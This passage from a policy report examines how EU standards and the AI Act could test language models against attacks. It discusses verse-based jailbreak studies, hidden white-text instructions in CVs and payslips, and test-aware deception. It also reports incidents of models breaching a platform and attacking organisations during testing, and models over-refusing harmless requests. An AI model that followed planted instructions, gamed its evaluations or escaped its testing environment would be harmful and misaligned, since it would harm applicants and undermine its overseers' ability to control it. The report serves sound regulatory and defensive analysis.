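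Small differences in these estimates can change the result. If a second laboratory estimates that copying the fingerprint takes a month rather than two weeks, the score rises from 13 to 15, and the lock passes at level 3 instead of failing.

The EU scheme tries to narrow the gap with shared reference cases and mutual inspection. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) draws on past evaluations to interpret the manual for one product group. It covers attacks as specific as those on the printer drawer of a tachograph, the device that records a lorry driver's hours. Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates must also be assessed by their peers at least every five years. A small community of specialists took decades to build this system, and nothing like it exists for attacks on language models.

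How hard a laboratory looks for vulnerabilities also depends on the level. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) states that evaluators need not test attacks beyond the claimed attacker's strength. It also calls for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if the last one was done 30 days or more before the final report, a sensible rule that few AI tests follow.

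### When a certified product breaks

Independent researchers have repeatedly broken products certified at high levels. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) name three well-known cases, ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, in which attackers could recover secret keys. They wrote software to match publicly known vulnerabilities to the certified products they affect, because the tens of thousands of certificates and reports are too unstructured to search by hand. They also identified security requirements associated with fewer and milder vulnerabilities. This is a correlation, but it is some evidence that evaluation requirements affect how secure products are.

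More recently, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported a flaw in the cryptographic software of Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. Someone with physical access, costly equipment and the right skills could use it to copy a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. These were probably not 80 independent searches, since laboratories may reuse earlier results for a component that many products share. Even so, the laboratories all missed the flaw, so agreement between laboratories does not prove that a test finds the flaws that matter.

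Roche notified the manufacturers before publishing. According to SC Media, the disclosure began on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed a tested patch on 26 July. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reports that Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had meanwhile replaced Infineon's software with its own. New keys were safe from May, but owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so those with older keys had to replace them or accept the risk. Roche advised that logging in with an affected key was still safer than logging in without one.

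The case predates the EU scheme, which now requires a company that learns of a possible vulnerability in a certified product to analyse it, using the points system where applicable. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity, the company must report it to the certification body. If only an attacker above the certified strength could exploit it, the certificate stands, but the company must keep monitoring the vulnerability. Otherwise, the company must propose a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate, or withdraws it if no remedy exists.

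The certification body can suspend a certificate in the meantime, for up to 42 days at first and a year at most, and the company must then tell its customers. National authorities also check at least 4 per cent of certificates every year, and a certificate normally lapses after five years. Under the regulation, a vulnerability must be analysed within a period that suits its seriousness, with no fixed number of days.

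## Can a conformity test cover attacks that change only style?

A conformity test can cover attacks that change a request's style but keep its meaning, if the standard lists the kinds of change a laboratory must try. As in tests with fake fingerprints, a good result is weak evidence about kinds of change the laboratory didn't try. Testing text is harder in one way, because somebody has to judge whether the rewritten request still means the same thing.

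### The verse study and its successors

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that rephrasing harmful requests as poems raised the average share of unsafe answers across 25 language models from 8 to 43 per cent (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*).

A standards committee should use these figures with care. The higher figure, 62 per cent, comes from a separate set of only 20 requests, which the researchers wrote themselves and which worked best, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). With 20 requests, a single answer changes a model's score by five percentage points. The larger set has 1,200 requests from a public benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, but it represents only one way of writing verse. Bisconti and colleagues also tested models at their default settings, without the extra filters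 a company might add to a product, whereas Article 15 applies to finished systems.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. They belong to Icaro Lab, which Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, describes as a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, "an AI safety evaluation company". They conclude that conformity assessments need additional tests with changes of style, which a company like DEXAI could sell. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, also seems to take part in the standards work, since StandICT.eu lists a Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi as "chair" for prEN 18229-2, the draft on transparency. In early 2026 that number still belonged to the joint draft on accuracy and robustness, so the role may originally have concerned robustness. None of this makes the figures wrong, but it makes independent replication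 more valuable.

In April 2026 the same laboratory published a larger test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). It found that 3.84 per cent of plainly worded requests produced unsafe answers across 31 models, compared with 37 to 65 per cent for five kinds of literary or scholarly rewriting. The rewritten versions also gave the model an extra task, so the higher rates do not reflect style alone.

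Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report more moderate results in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They put 370 harmful requests to five older models in plain English and in four other forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation but no verse. No form was consistently more dangerous than plain English. Six of the 20 comparisons with plain English showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the model was safer with the new form. However, between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in plain English and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

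No independent group appears to have repeated the verse test on models from late 2026, so the size of the effect on current products is unknown.

### Attack or unusual input?

Whether prEN 18282 covers attacks written in verse depends on which of its definitions a laboratory applies. Turning a prose request into a poem changes nearly every word, which is hardly a "small perturbation", so the poem falls outside the draft's definition of an adversarial example. Model evasion fits better because CEN-CENELEC extends it to "classes of inputs", and verse is such a class. A request in verse may also count as direct prompt injection if it contains instructions meant to turn the system against its intended use.

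If the draft is read strictly, providers need to test only small perturbations, so it would require defences against attacks written in verse but no test of those defences. The working group could close this gap by adopting the Act's wording, which sets no limit on the size of a perturbation.

Many high-risk systems receive unusual styles in ordinary use. Pupils write essays in dialect or in a second language, and occasionally hand in a poem, without trying to trick the marking software. If the style changes the mark for no good reason, the system has a robustness problem under Article 15(4), and a test for this belongs in the planned robustness standard. The system may also be discriminatory. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines how language models respond to wording associated with women or with men, such as hedges and tag questions. A CV screener that marked down hedging could put women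 at a disadvantage.

Which standard applies depends on the writer's intention, which is even harder to detect here than with white text. An applicant who asks a chatbot to rewrite a CV in a more confident tone changes only the style and may rise several places in the ranking. This breaks no rule, and most employers would call it good preparation. A laboratory can avoid having to determine intention by testing the effect of the change instead. If two versions of a CV contain the same qualifications, the screener should rank them about equally, regardless of who wrote them or why. The groups writing the two standards would need to refer to the same test, or providers would have to run it twice under different names.

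### A clause for an essay grader

Take software that marks essays in a school-leaving examination, a high-risk use under the education heading of Annex III. Pupils can also ask it questions in a chat window. A clause for this product starts with the behaviours to protect. The software must give essays that deserve the same mark the same mark, to within one point out of 20, and the chat must never reveal another pupil's result. With invented figures, the clause could continue as follows:

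> For each protected behaviour, the laboratory shall test 1,000 items in plain wording and one rewritten version of each item in every listed family. In each family, the system's failure rate shall be at most 5 per cent and at most 2 percentage points above its rate in plain wording. Its refusal rate on harmless requests shall also be at most 2 percentage points above its rate in plain wording.

Each family is a kind of change that keeps the meaning the same. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) uses register, surface noise and structure because a system that is stable under one kind of change may be unstable under another. It applies each at several strengths. The table adds genre and language, which tests on harmful requests have used. Each example rewrites the question "Why did I lose marks on paragraph two?"

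| Family | What changes | Example | How the meaning can slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Politeness, hedging, slang | "Sorry to bother you, I was sort of wondering why paragraph two lost marks" | Irony or an insult can change what the writer wants |
| Surface noise | Spelling, spacing, capitals | "why did i loose marks on paragrph 2??" | A typing error can produce a different word |
| Structure | Length, word order, question or command | "Explain the marks lost on paragraph two." | A shorter version can drop a condition |
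| Genre | Verse, dialogue, letter | The same question as a rhyme | Imagery can make the question vague |
| Language | Translation, mixed languages | The same question in Polish | Some school terms have no exact equivalent |

The clause limits both the failure rate and the deterioration because either limit alone can be misleading. MLCommons measures deterioration with its Resilience Gap, the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and under attack. All 39 models it tested were less safe under attack. But an essay grader that failed on 20 per cent of plain items and 21 per cent of rewritten ones would have a gap of only one percentage point, even though it would be too unreliable for any school to buy.

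A limit on the ratio between the two rates has a different fault, because it can be stricter with models that give fewer unsafe answers. In the verse study, the rate of unsafe answers rose almost fivefold for OpenAI's models, from 1.8 to 8.7 per cent, and just over threefold for Mistral's, from 21.9 to 70.7 per cent.

Averages can also hide large changes for individual items, because a new style may fix some failures while causing others. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 24 requests that it had handled safely in English and safe answers to 2 that it had not, a net rise of 22 unsafe answers in 370. In most of their comparisons, the two kinds of change came closer to cancelling out. An essay grader could likewise give formal and informal essays the same average mark while individual pupils gained or lost three points. The laboratory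 therefore has to compare the two versions of each essay, as the clause requires, not just the two averages.

### Who decides that the meaning is the same?

If rewriting a question changes its meaning, a different answer is not a failure. To guard against this, Bisconti and colleagues checked whether each rewritten request still belonged to the same category of harm, and discarded fewer than 1 per cent. This check is coarse because two quite different requests can share a category.

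Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate whether each version of a request kept the original intent. Leaving out the versions that changed the intent made little difference to the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests with an unsafe answer in at least one form fell from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent. The model that rated intent also graded the answers, so an error in interpreting a request could have affected both steps.

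In *It's How You Ask*, people checked 60 matched pairs of prompts to see whether the rewriting had kept the task. Three of them also rated how realistic the prompts looked, and real prompts scored 4.37 on a five-point scale while rewritten ones scored 3.84. Realism matters much less for a test of attacks than for a robustness test, which is about what pupils actually write, because an attacker doesn't care whether a message looks natural.

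In a conformity test, people with no stake in the result should decide which pairs to keep, and they should do so before the system has answered anything. A provider that could discard pairs afterwards would be tempted to discard the ones on which its product failed. Two teachers could read each pair independently, and the laboratory would drop the pairs on which they disagreed and report how many it dropped. Dropping these pairs would still make the test somewhat easier, because teachers will probably disagree most about the strangest versions, which are also the most likely to confuse the software.

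Essays are harder to check than questions in the chat window because style is part of what teachers mark. A formal letter rewritten in slang keeps its content but deserves a lower mark. The teachers therefore have to decide whether both versions deserve the same mark, not just whether they mean the same thing. How consistently teachers mark limits how strict the clause can be. If two examiners typically differed by two points on the same essay, a tolerance of one point would be unreasonable.

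With 1,000 items and five families, each teacher would also have to read 5,000 pairs, which takes about 83 hours at a minute per pair. An examination board could afford that for a set of items it uses for several products, but a small company testing one product would find it expensive.

### Choosing the families

A committee could base the list of styles on how the people who write to the system usually write. Pupils, for example, make typing errors and mix languages but seldom write like civil servants. Letters in heavy official language would be normal input for a system that assesses benefit applications, because advice centres often help people write them.

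Each family then needs a definition that two laboratories would apply in the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model rewords questions using a fixed list of instructions, such as reordering clauses or replacing words with safe synonyms. The list has seven entries for tone: formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive and inquisitive. A standard could adopt a list like this almost unchanged. Surface noise is even easier to define, because the standard can specify its strength, for example three typing errors per hundred words.

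Genre is the hardest to define. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated more than 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models and found that the models overused a few words, opening phrases and rhymes. A verse family written by software would therefore be narrow, and a system could pass it and still fail on a poem written by a pupil. The verse study's rates fit this, at 62 per cent for the poems that the researchers wrote and 43 per cent for the rest, although the two sets contained different requests. People should write at least some of the items in a genre family.

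No list of styles will be complete. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers behind the verse study, told DW that a text can be rewritten in "infinitely many ways". Zhou and colleagues found that testing a single form revealed about 53 per cent of the requests on which a model failed in any of the five forms they used, and testing three forms revealed about 85 per cent. They warn that these figures describe only their set, in which three of the four rewritten forms depend on the same translation software.

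Random sampling gives little assurance either. If a laboratory draws five families at random from a large collection and the system passes all five, the calculation used for trials without a failure shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system could still fail on up to 45 per cent of the collection. In practice the assurance is weaker still, because nobody has a complete collection to draw from.

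A standard can still reduce the problem by requiring the laboratory to add one family of attacks that is not on the list and that the provider does not know in advance. If the essay grader fails on 2 per cent of items in the five listed families but on 30 per cent in the sixth, its provider probably prepared it for the list. The test report should also name the families, as a biometric report names the species of fake. A school with many pupils who are still learning the language could then see whether the test covered writing like theirs.

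### When the grader is wrong

A laboratory that has thousands of answers to assess will usually let a language model decide which of them are failures. Such a grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the result with a formula from 1978 that also serves for medical screening tests:

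true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent, and flags 6 per cent of the chat's answers for revealing another pupil's result. The true rate is then (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 34 reveal a result. The grader flags 31 of these and 29 answers that do not, so nearly half of its 60 flags are wrong. Under the clause's limit of 5 per cent, the product fails on the raw figure but passes on the corrected one.

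Error rates of this size are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent when classifying 164 pairs of comments as similar or not.

The correction depends on how well the laboratory can estimate the grader's error rates from answers that people have also labelled. If people had labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable answers, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 7 per cent for the essay grader's chat, which is too wide to decide whether the product meets the limit.

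Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the great majority of answers in the test are acceptable. With 1,000 labelled acceptable answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 1.5 and 5.7 per cent. But that is more answers than the test contains, so the laboratory could have had people label the test answers directly. The correction saves work only if the laboratory can reuse the labelled answers for many products. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such reuse assumes the grader's errors stay the same from one model to the next.

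That assumption may not hold in style tests, even for a single product. A chat asked a question in verse may reply in verse, and a grader calibrated on plain answers may misclassify the reply. Suppose the chat reveals results in 3.4 per cent of cases whatever the style, but the grader's specificity drops to 90 per cent for answers in verse. The grader will flag 12.8 per cent of them, and the product will seem twice as bad although its behaviour has not changed. The laboratory therefore needs labelled answers from each family.

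A stricter clause, under which an item fails if any of its versions fails, would make the grader's mistakes matter even more. With a specificity of 97 per cent and independent errors, the grader would wrongly flag at least one version in about 14 per cent of the items that the system handled correctly in all five versions, so people would have to check every flag.

The published studies of style have the same problem. Bisconti and colleagues graded answers by majority vote of three language models, but all three were among the 25 models under test, so they graded some of their own answers. People labelled 600 of about 60,000 answers. The paper reports strong agreement between these labels and the graders' verdicts, but no sensitivity or specificity.

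Zhou and colleagues chose a grader from a company whose models they did not test, and it agreed well with a human annotator. They also had a second grader from another company label 250 of the answers. The two graders flagged 21 and 19 answers as unsafe, and the reported agreement implies that both flagged the same answer in only 14 cases. Some of the 5 to 13 per cent of newly unsafe requests may therefore be grader error.

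*Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that if a grader flags nothing in a product's output, the correction formula breaks down, and only independent human labels can show whether the product made no mistakes or the grader missed them.

### Training on the test, secret tests and refused poems

Training on a public test does more damage when the test's items are public than when only its families are. A provider that trains its essay grader on thousands of slang essays to pass the register family improves the product for pupils who write that way, but training on the 1,000 essays in the test may improve only the score. The standard should therefore publish the families and the rules for producing items, and laboratories should produce new items for each test.

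New items will not always be equally difficult. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades each system against a reference system, and "Very Good" means somewhat better than the reference. A laboratory could run the same reference system on every new set of items. If the reference system failed more often than before, the new items were harder.

Keeping the items secret would stop providers from training on them, but it conflicts with the rules for harmonised standards. The Commission wants tests that others can reproduce, and after the *Malamud* judgment a committee could hardly keep a list of items secret in an annex. Schools solve a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret until the examination. A standard could likewise publish the families and let the laboratories choose the items.

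However, this works only if someone other than the provider runs the test. Providers of essay graders and CV screeners may assess their own products, so they would see every test item.

A random draw of test items would need no secrecy. The provider first registers the exact version it wants to test. An unpredictable number, such as the result of the next national lottery, then determines which items the test contains. Anyone can repeat the draw later and check that the provider did not pick easy items. The provider could still change a few settings after a failure and draw again, so the standard would have to require it to report every draw.

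When a language model writes the texts in a family, the provider would also have to keep those texts, because the same model can word its output differently each time. When Zhou and colleagues repeated requests to DeepSeek-V3 at the setting meant to remove randomness, 98 per cent of the repeats differed in wording.

Tests of style may also make systems refuse too many harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every question in verse would never reveal a result to someone who asked that way, but it would also refuse a pupil who asked in rhyme about their own essay. Zhou and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 6 to 18 per cent of harmless requests were answered in plain wording but refused in at least one other form. The opposite error, refusing a harmful request in plain wording but answering it in another form, was about as common, although the harmless and harmful requests were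 not matched item by item.

*Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. One part of the index tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model cannot do well simply by avoiding a subject.

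Such a score is more useful for ranking models than as a pass mark. In an average that counted refusals twice, a system that refused everything would still get 67 points out of 100. The clause for the essay grader therefore has a separate limit for harmless requests. To make the limit meaningful, each harmless item should closely resemble a forbidden one in the same style, such as "What mark did I get?" and "What mark did Anna get?" in matching rhymes.

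The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis deliberately left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. A standard for high-risk systems has to cover these areas, because high-risk uses such as marking essays and ranking applicants depend on judgement.

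## What applies to general-purpose AI models?

The language models in the verse study are general-purpose AI models, which a separate chapter of the AI Act governs. Its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, apply to nearly every company that puts such a model on the EU market. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 applies to CV screeners.

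*Article 55*, as reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires developers to evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

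A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on these models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the main guidance on Article 55 assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website that the threshold might soon become unsuitable.

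| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A finished high-risk system | A model, whatever products use it |
| Aim | The system keeps working properly under attack | The model does not cause or enable large-scale harm |
| Typical attack | An applicant hides text in a CV | A user tricks a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment | None, but the developer must evaluate the model |
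| Supervisor | Usually a national authority | The AI Office |

The word "cybersecurity" also has different meanings in the two articles. In Article 15 it covers crafted inputs, while in Article 55 it mainly means keeping the model from being stolen or leaked. Article 55 covers crafted inputs under adversarial testing instead, although recital 115 mentions the circumvention of safety measures under cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, developers should test models, particularly before their first release, and may use their own staff or independent outsiders.

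### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 gives little detail on adversarial testing, just as Article 15 gives little on resilience. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. It is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with input from companies, academics and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. In November 2025 Bertuzzi listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had signed the safety commitments.

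For adversarial testing, the chapter calls for state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning techniques that bring out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the effort must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. Testers may have to give the model more computing time, connect it to tools or retrain it for the task. For example, a model that fails a hacking exercise in one attempt without tools may succeed with a command line and fifty attempts, and a real criminal would have both. The chapter also calls for developers to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make the result worthless.

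Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests or filtering its answers, must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. The chapter covers jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model to remove its refusals. The robustness required depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download it, filters on the developer's servers offer no protection, and an attacker can try to remove the refusals without interference. Developers must also assess whether someone could bypass their safeguards and whether these may weaken over time.

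Signatories must have qualified independent experts assess the model unless it is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. Testing those versions lets evaluators measure the model's capabilities separately from the effect of its safeguards.

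Signatories submit to the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and tests. They also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm, such as to health.

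The chapter sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. The Act says that codes of practice should contain key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said not to expect any in the final text. Instead, signatories must generally adopt at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code's glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research, beyond best practice, while the Commission's request for harmonised standards asks only for generally accepted good practice. The Code can therefore adapt to new attacks faster than a standard can, but companies have less certainty about what is sufficient.

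### Test or judgement?

An outsider could check parts of most commitments by running tests or reading documents. The remaining parts require someone to judge what is sufficient, adequate or acceptable.

| Commitment | What a test or a document can show | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model at full strength | Whether a second team gets more out of the same model | Which misusers to imitate |
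| Keep safeguards robust | How many attacks succeed with a stated effort | How many successes are too many |
| Use outside evaluators | Who tested the model, when and with what access | Whether they were qualified, and whether a failed search was thorough |
| Protect the model from theft | Whether testers can reach it | Which thieves to expect |
| Accept or reject the remaining risk | Whether the company set its risk levels in advance | Whether those levels are acceptable |
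| Report incidents on time | The dates | Whether an incident was serious |

Suppose two teams each spend a week attacking a chatbot's safeguards, and both get harmful answers to 8 of 100 requests for help with hacking. The measurement is reproducible, but the Code does not specify whether 8 is too many. One working attack on a hospital network would matter far more than eight badly written phishing emails. The developer has to defend its judgement in its report, and the AI Office can disagree.

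Developers also write the safety framework against which the AI Office will judge much of this. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a template for one, with example wording and placeholder sections. The template's headings include mitigation effectiveness and standards for model evaluations. Two companies could complete it correctly and still set very different limits.

### Relying on the Code

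Until harmonised standards exist, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory still has to show that it kept its commitments. But the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

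Companies that don't sign the Code have to show that they comply by another adequate means. In practice, the AI Office may still judge them against the Code. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in December 2026 that the AI Office expects companies to sign it or to comply with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

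The Act allows the Commission to request harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and following a cited standard would give a presumption of conformity. All ten subjects of the June 2025 request concern high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether the Commission has made a separate request for models. The first standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, was cited about three years and five months after the first request for AI standards. At that pace, a standard for models requested today would be cited in spring 2030. The Commission could also adopt common specifications for the duties that apply to these models.

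Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but no European standard yet provides them. Each developer chooses its own methods, which can come from public benchmarks or evaluation groups.

### What developers publish

Developers present much of their public evidence in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its testing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared disclosures on eight companies' models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models are now old, but the comparison still shows why figures from different companies may not match.

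For example, the disclosures include "pass@5" results for tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under this metric, a model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds, so a 20 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt becomes a 67 per cent chance of passing. If two identical models were scored differently, a reader who saw only the percentages could think one was far more dangerous. The comparison also records flexible limits on how much text a model may generate during hacking tests, which can similarly change the results.

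A company that gives its testers more attempts, better tools and a version of the model without safeguards will usually publish more alarming figures than one that tests briefly, which gives companies an incentive to test less. Likewise, a low jailbreak success rate can mean strong safeguards or a weak attack. Two companies' figures are comparable only if their system cards show that the test conditions matched, including which safeguards were switched on.

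The AI Office is better placed than the public to compare two models' figures, because signatories give it their full model reports. The Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. Even with full reports, the AI Office can compare the figures only if the reports contain enough detail to repeat the tests, or if it has someone run the same test on both models.

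### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to demand such tests since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can request information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks and, as a last resort, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

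The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described, including protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, what developers do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Separate questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies.

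Two incidents then took up much of the agenda. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

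In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute also matters for adversarial testing, because developers do much of it before release. If the exemption covered everything before release, the AI Office could find it hard to act on a dangerous test until the model was on the market.

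What applies may depend on how the companies were already using the models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk.

By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The results do not appear to be public. The AI Office has limited staff for such work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

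### A bank that rents its model

Suppose a bank builds software that reads loan applications, including uploaded payslips, and gives each applicant a credit score. The software uses a language model from an American developer. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use under Annex III. The bank is both provider and deployer because it puts the system into service under its own name and its own staff use it. An applicant hides an instruction in white text in a payslip, telling the model to treat the income as permanent.

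| Role | What it must test | What it must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Systemic risks, if Article 55 applies | Evaluation and adversarial test records to the AI Office, and a description of the model to the bank |
| Bank as provider | The whole system, against errors and attacks | Technical documentation to the authorities, and instructions for use to its staff |
| Bank as deployer | Effects on applicants' fundamental rights | The results of that assessment to the authorities |

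The developer may have met Article 55 in full without testing the model on payslips. Its adversarial tests check whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and a wrongly approved loan is not a systemic risk. Some of the tests may involve instructions hidden in documents, because these can also hijack an AI agent, but the developer does not have to test how they affect credit decisions.

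The bank doesn't automatically receive the test results either. The documents a developer must give its business customers cover things such as the model's permitted uses, its size, the input it accepts and how to integrate it, and must help customers understand its capabilities and limitations. The detailed account of adversarial testing goes in a second set of documents, which the developer keeps for the AI Office. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission (2025)) follows the same division and leaves the second set to the Safety and Security chapter. If the model is open source and carries no systemic risk, its developer doesn't have to document it for customers.

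The bank therefore has to get the rest through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. It should ask for these four things:

- the exact version of the model, with notice before any change
- the results of tests with hidden instructions, including the number of attempts
- permission to attack the model, since terms of use often forbid attempts to get round safeguards
- a contact for reporting weaknesses.

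The notice matters because the bank's evidence applies only to the version it tested.

The bank then tests the assembled system with payslips like those its customers send. A developer can't do this, because it does not know how the bank extracts text, what the prompt says or how a score turns into a refusal. If the bank also retrains the model on its own loan files, it normally remains a customer of the developer. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it would become a model provider if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which few banks will come near.

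The bank's deadline doesn't align well with those of model developers. Its duties under Article 15 begin on 2 December 2027, while developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A bank building on one of those models now may find that its developer has little paperwork ready. The Commission is also collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment, which Uuk describes. The bank will have to use the template once it is final.

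The two companies also answer to different supervisors. A national authority, normally the financial supervisor, checks the bank's system, while the AI Office checks the model. If the national authority can't get information about the model that it needs for an investigation, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

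The bank can also complain to the AI Office through its channel for companies that build on other developers' models. This would help if the developer withheld required documents or neglected the model's cybersecurity. It would help much less if the documents were complete but the model followed instructions written in payslips, because Article 55 does not require the developer to fix that weakness unless it creates a systemic risk. The bank would then have to rely on its contract, remove hidden text before the model reads the payslip, or change supplier and test again.

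## Who should set the pass mark, and who checks it?

A bank can test its credit software on a thousand payslips with hidden instructions, but no law or cited standard sets how many of those instructions may succeed. JTC 21 could set a single limit for all high-risk systems in the cybersecurity standard. It could let each provider set its own limit, as the few sentences on acceptance criteria in the enquiry draft probably do. Or it could leave the limits to separate standards for fields such as recruitment, credit and medical imaging.

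### One figure for all systems

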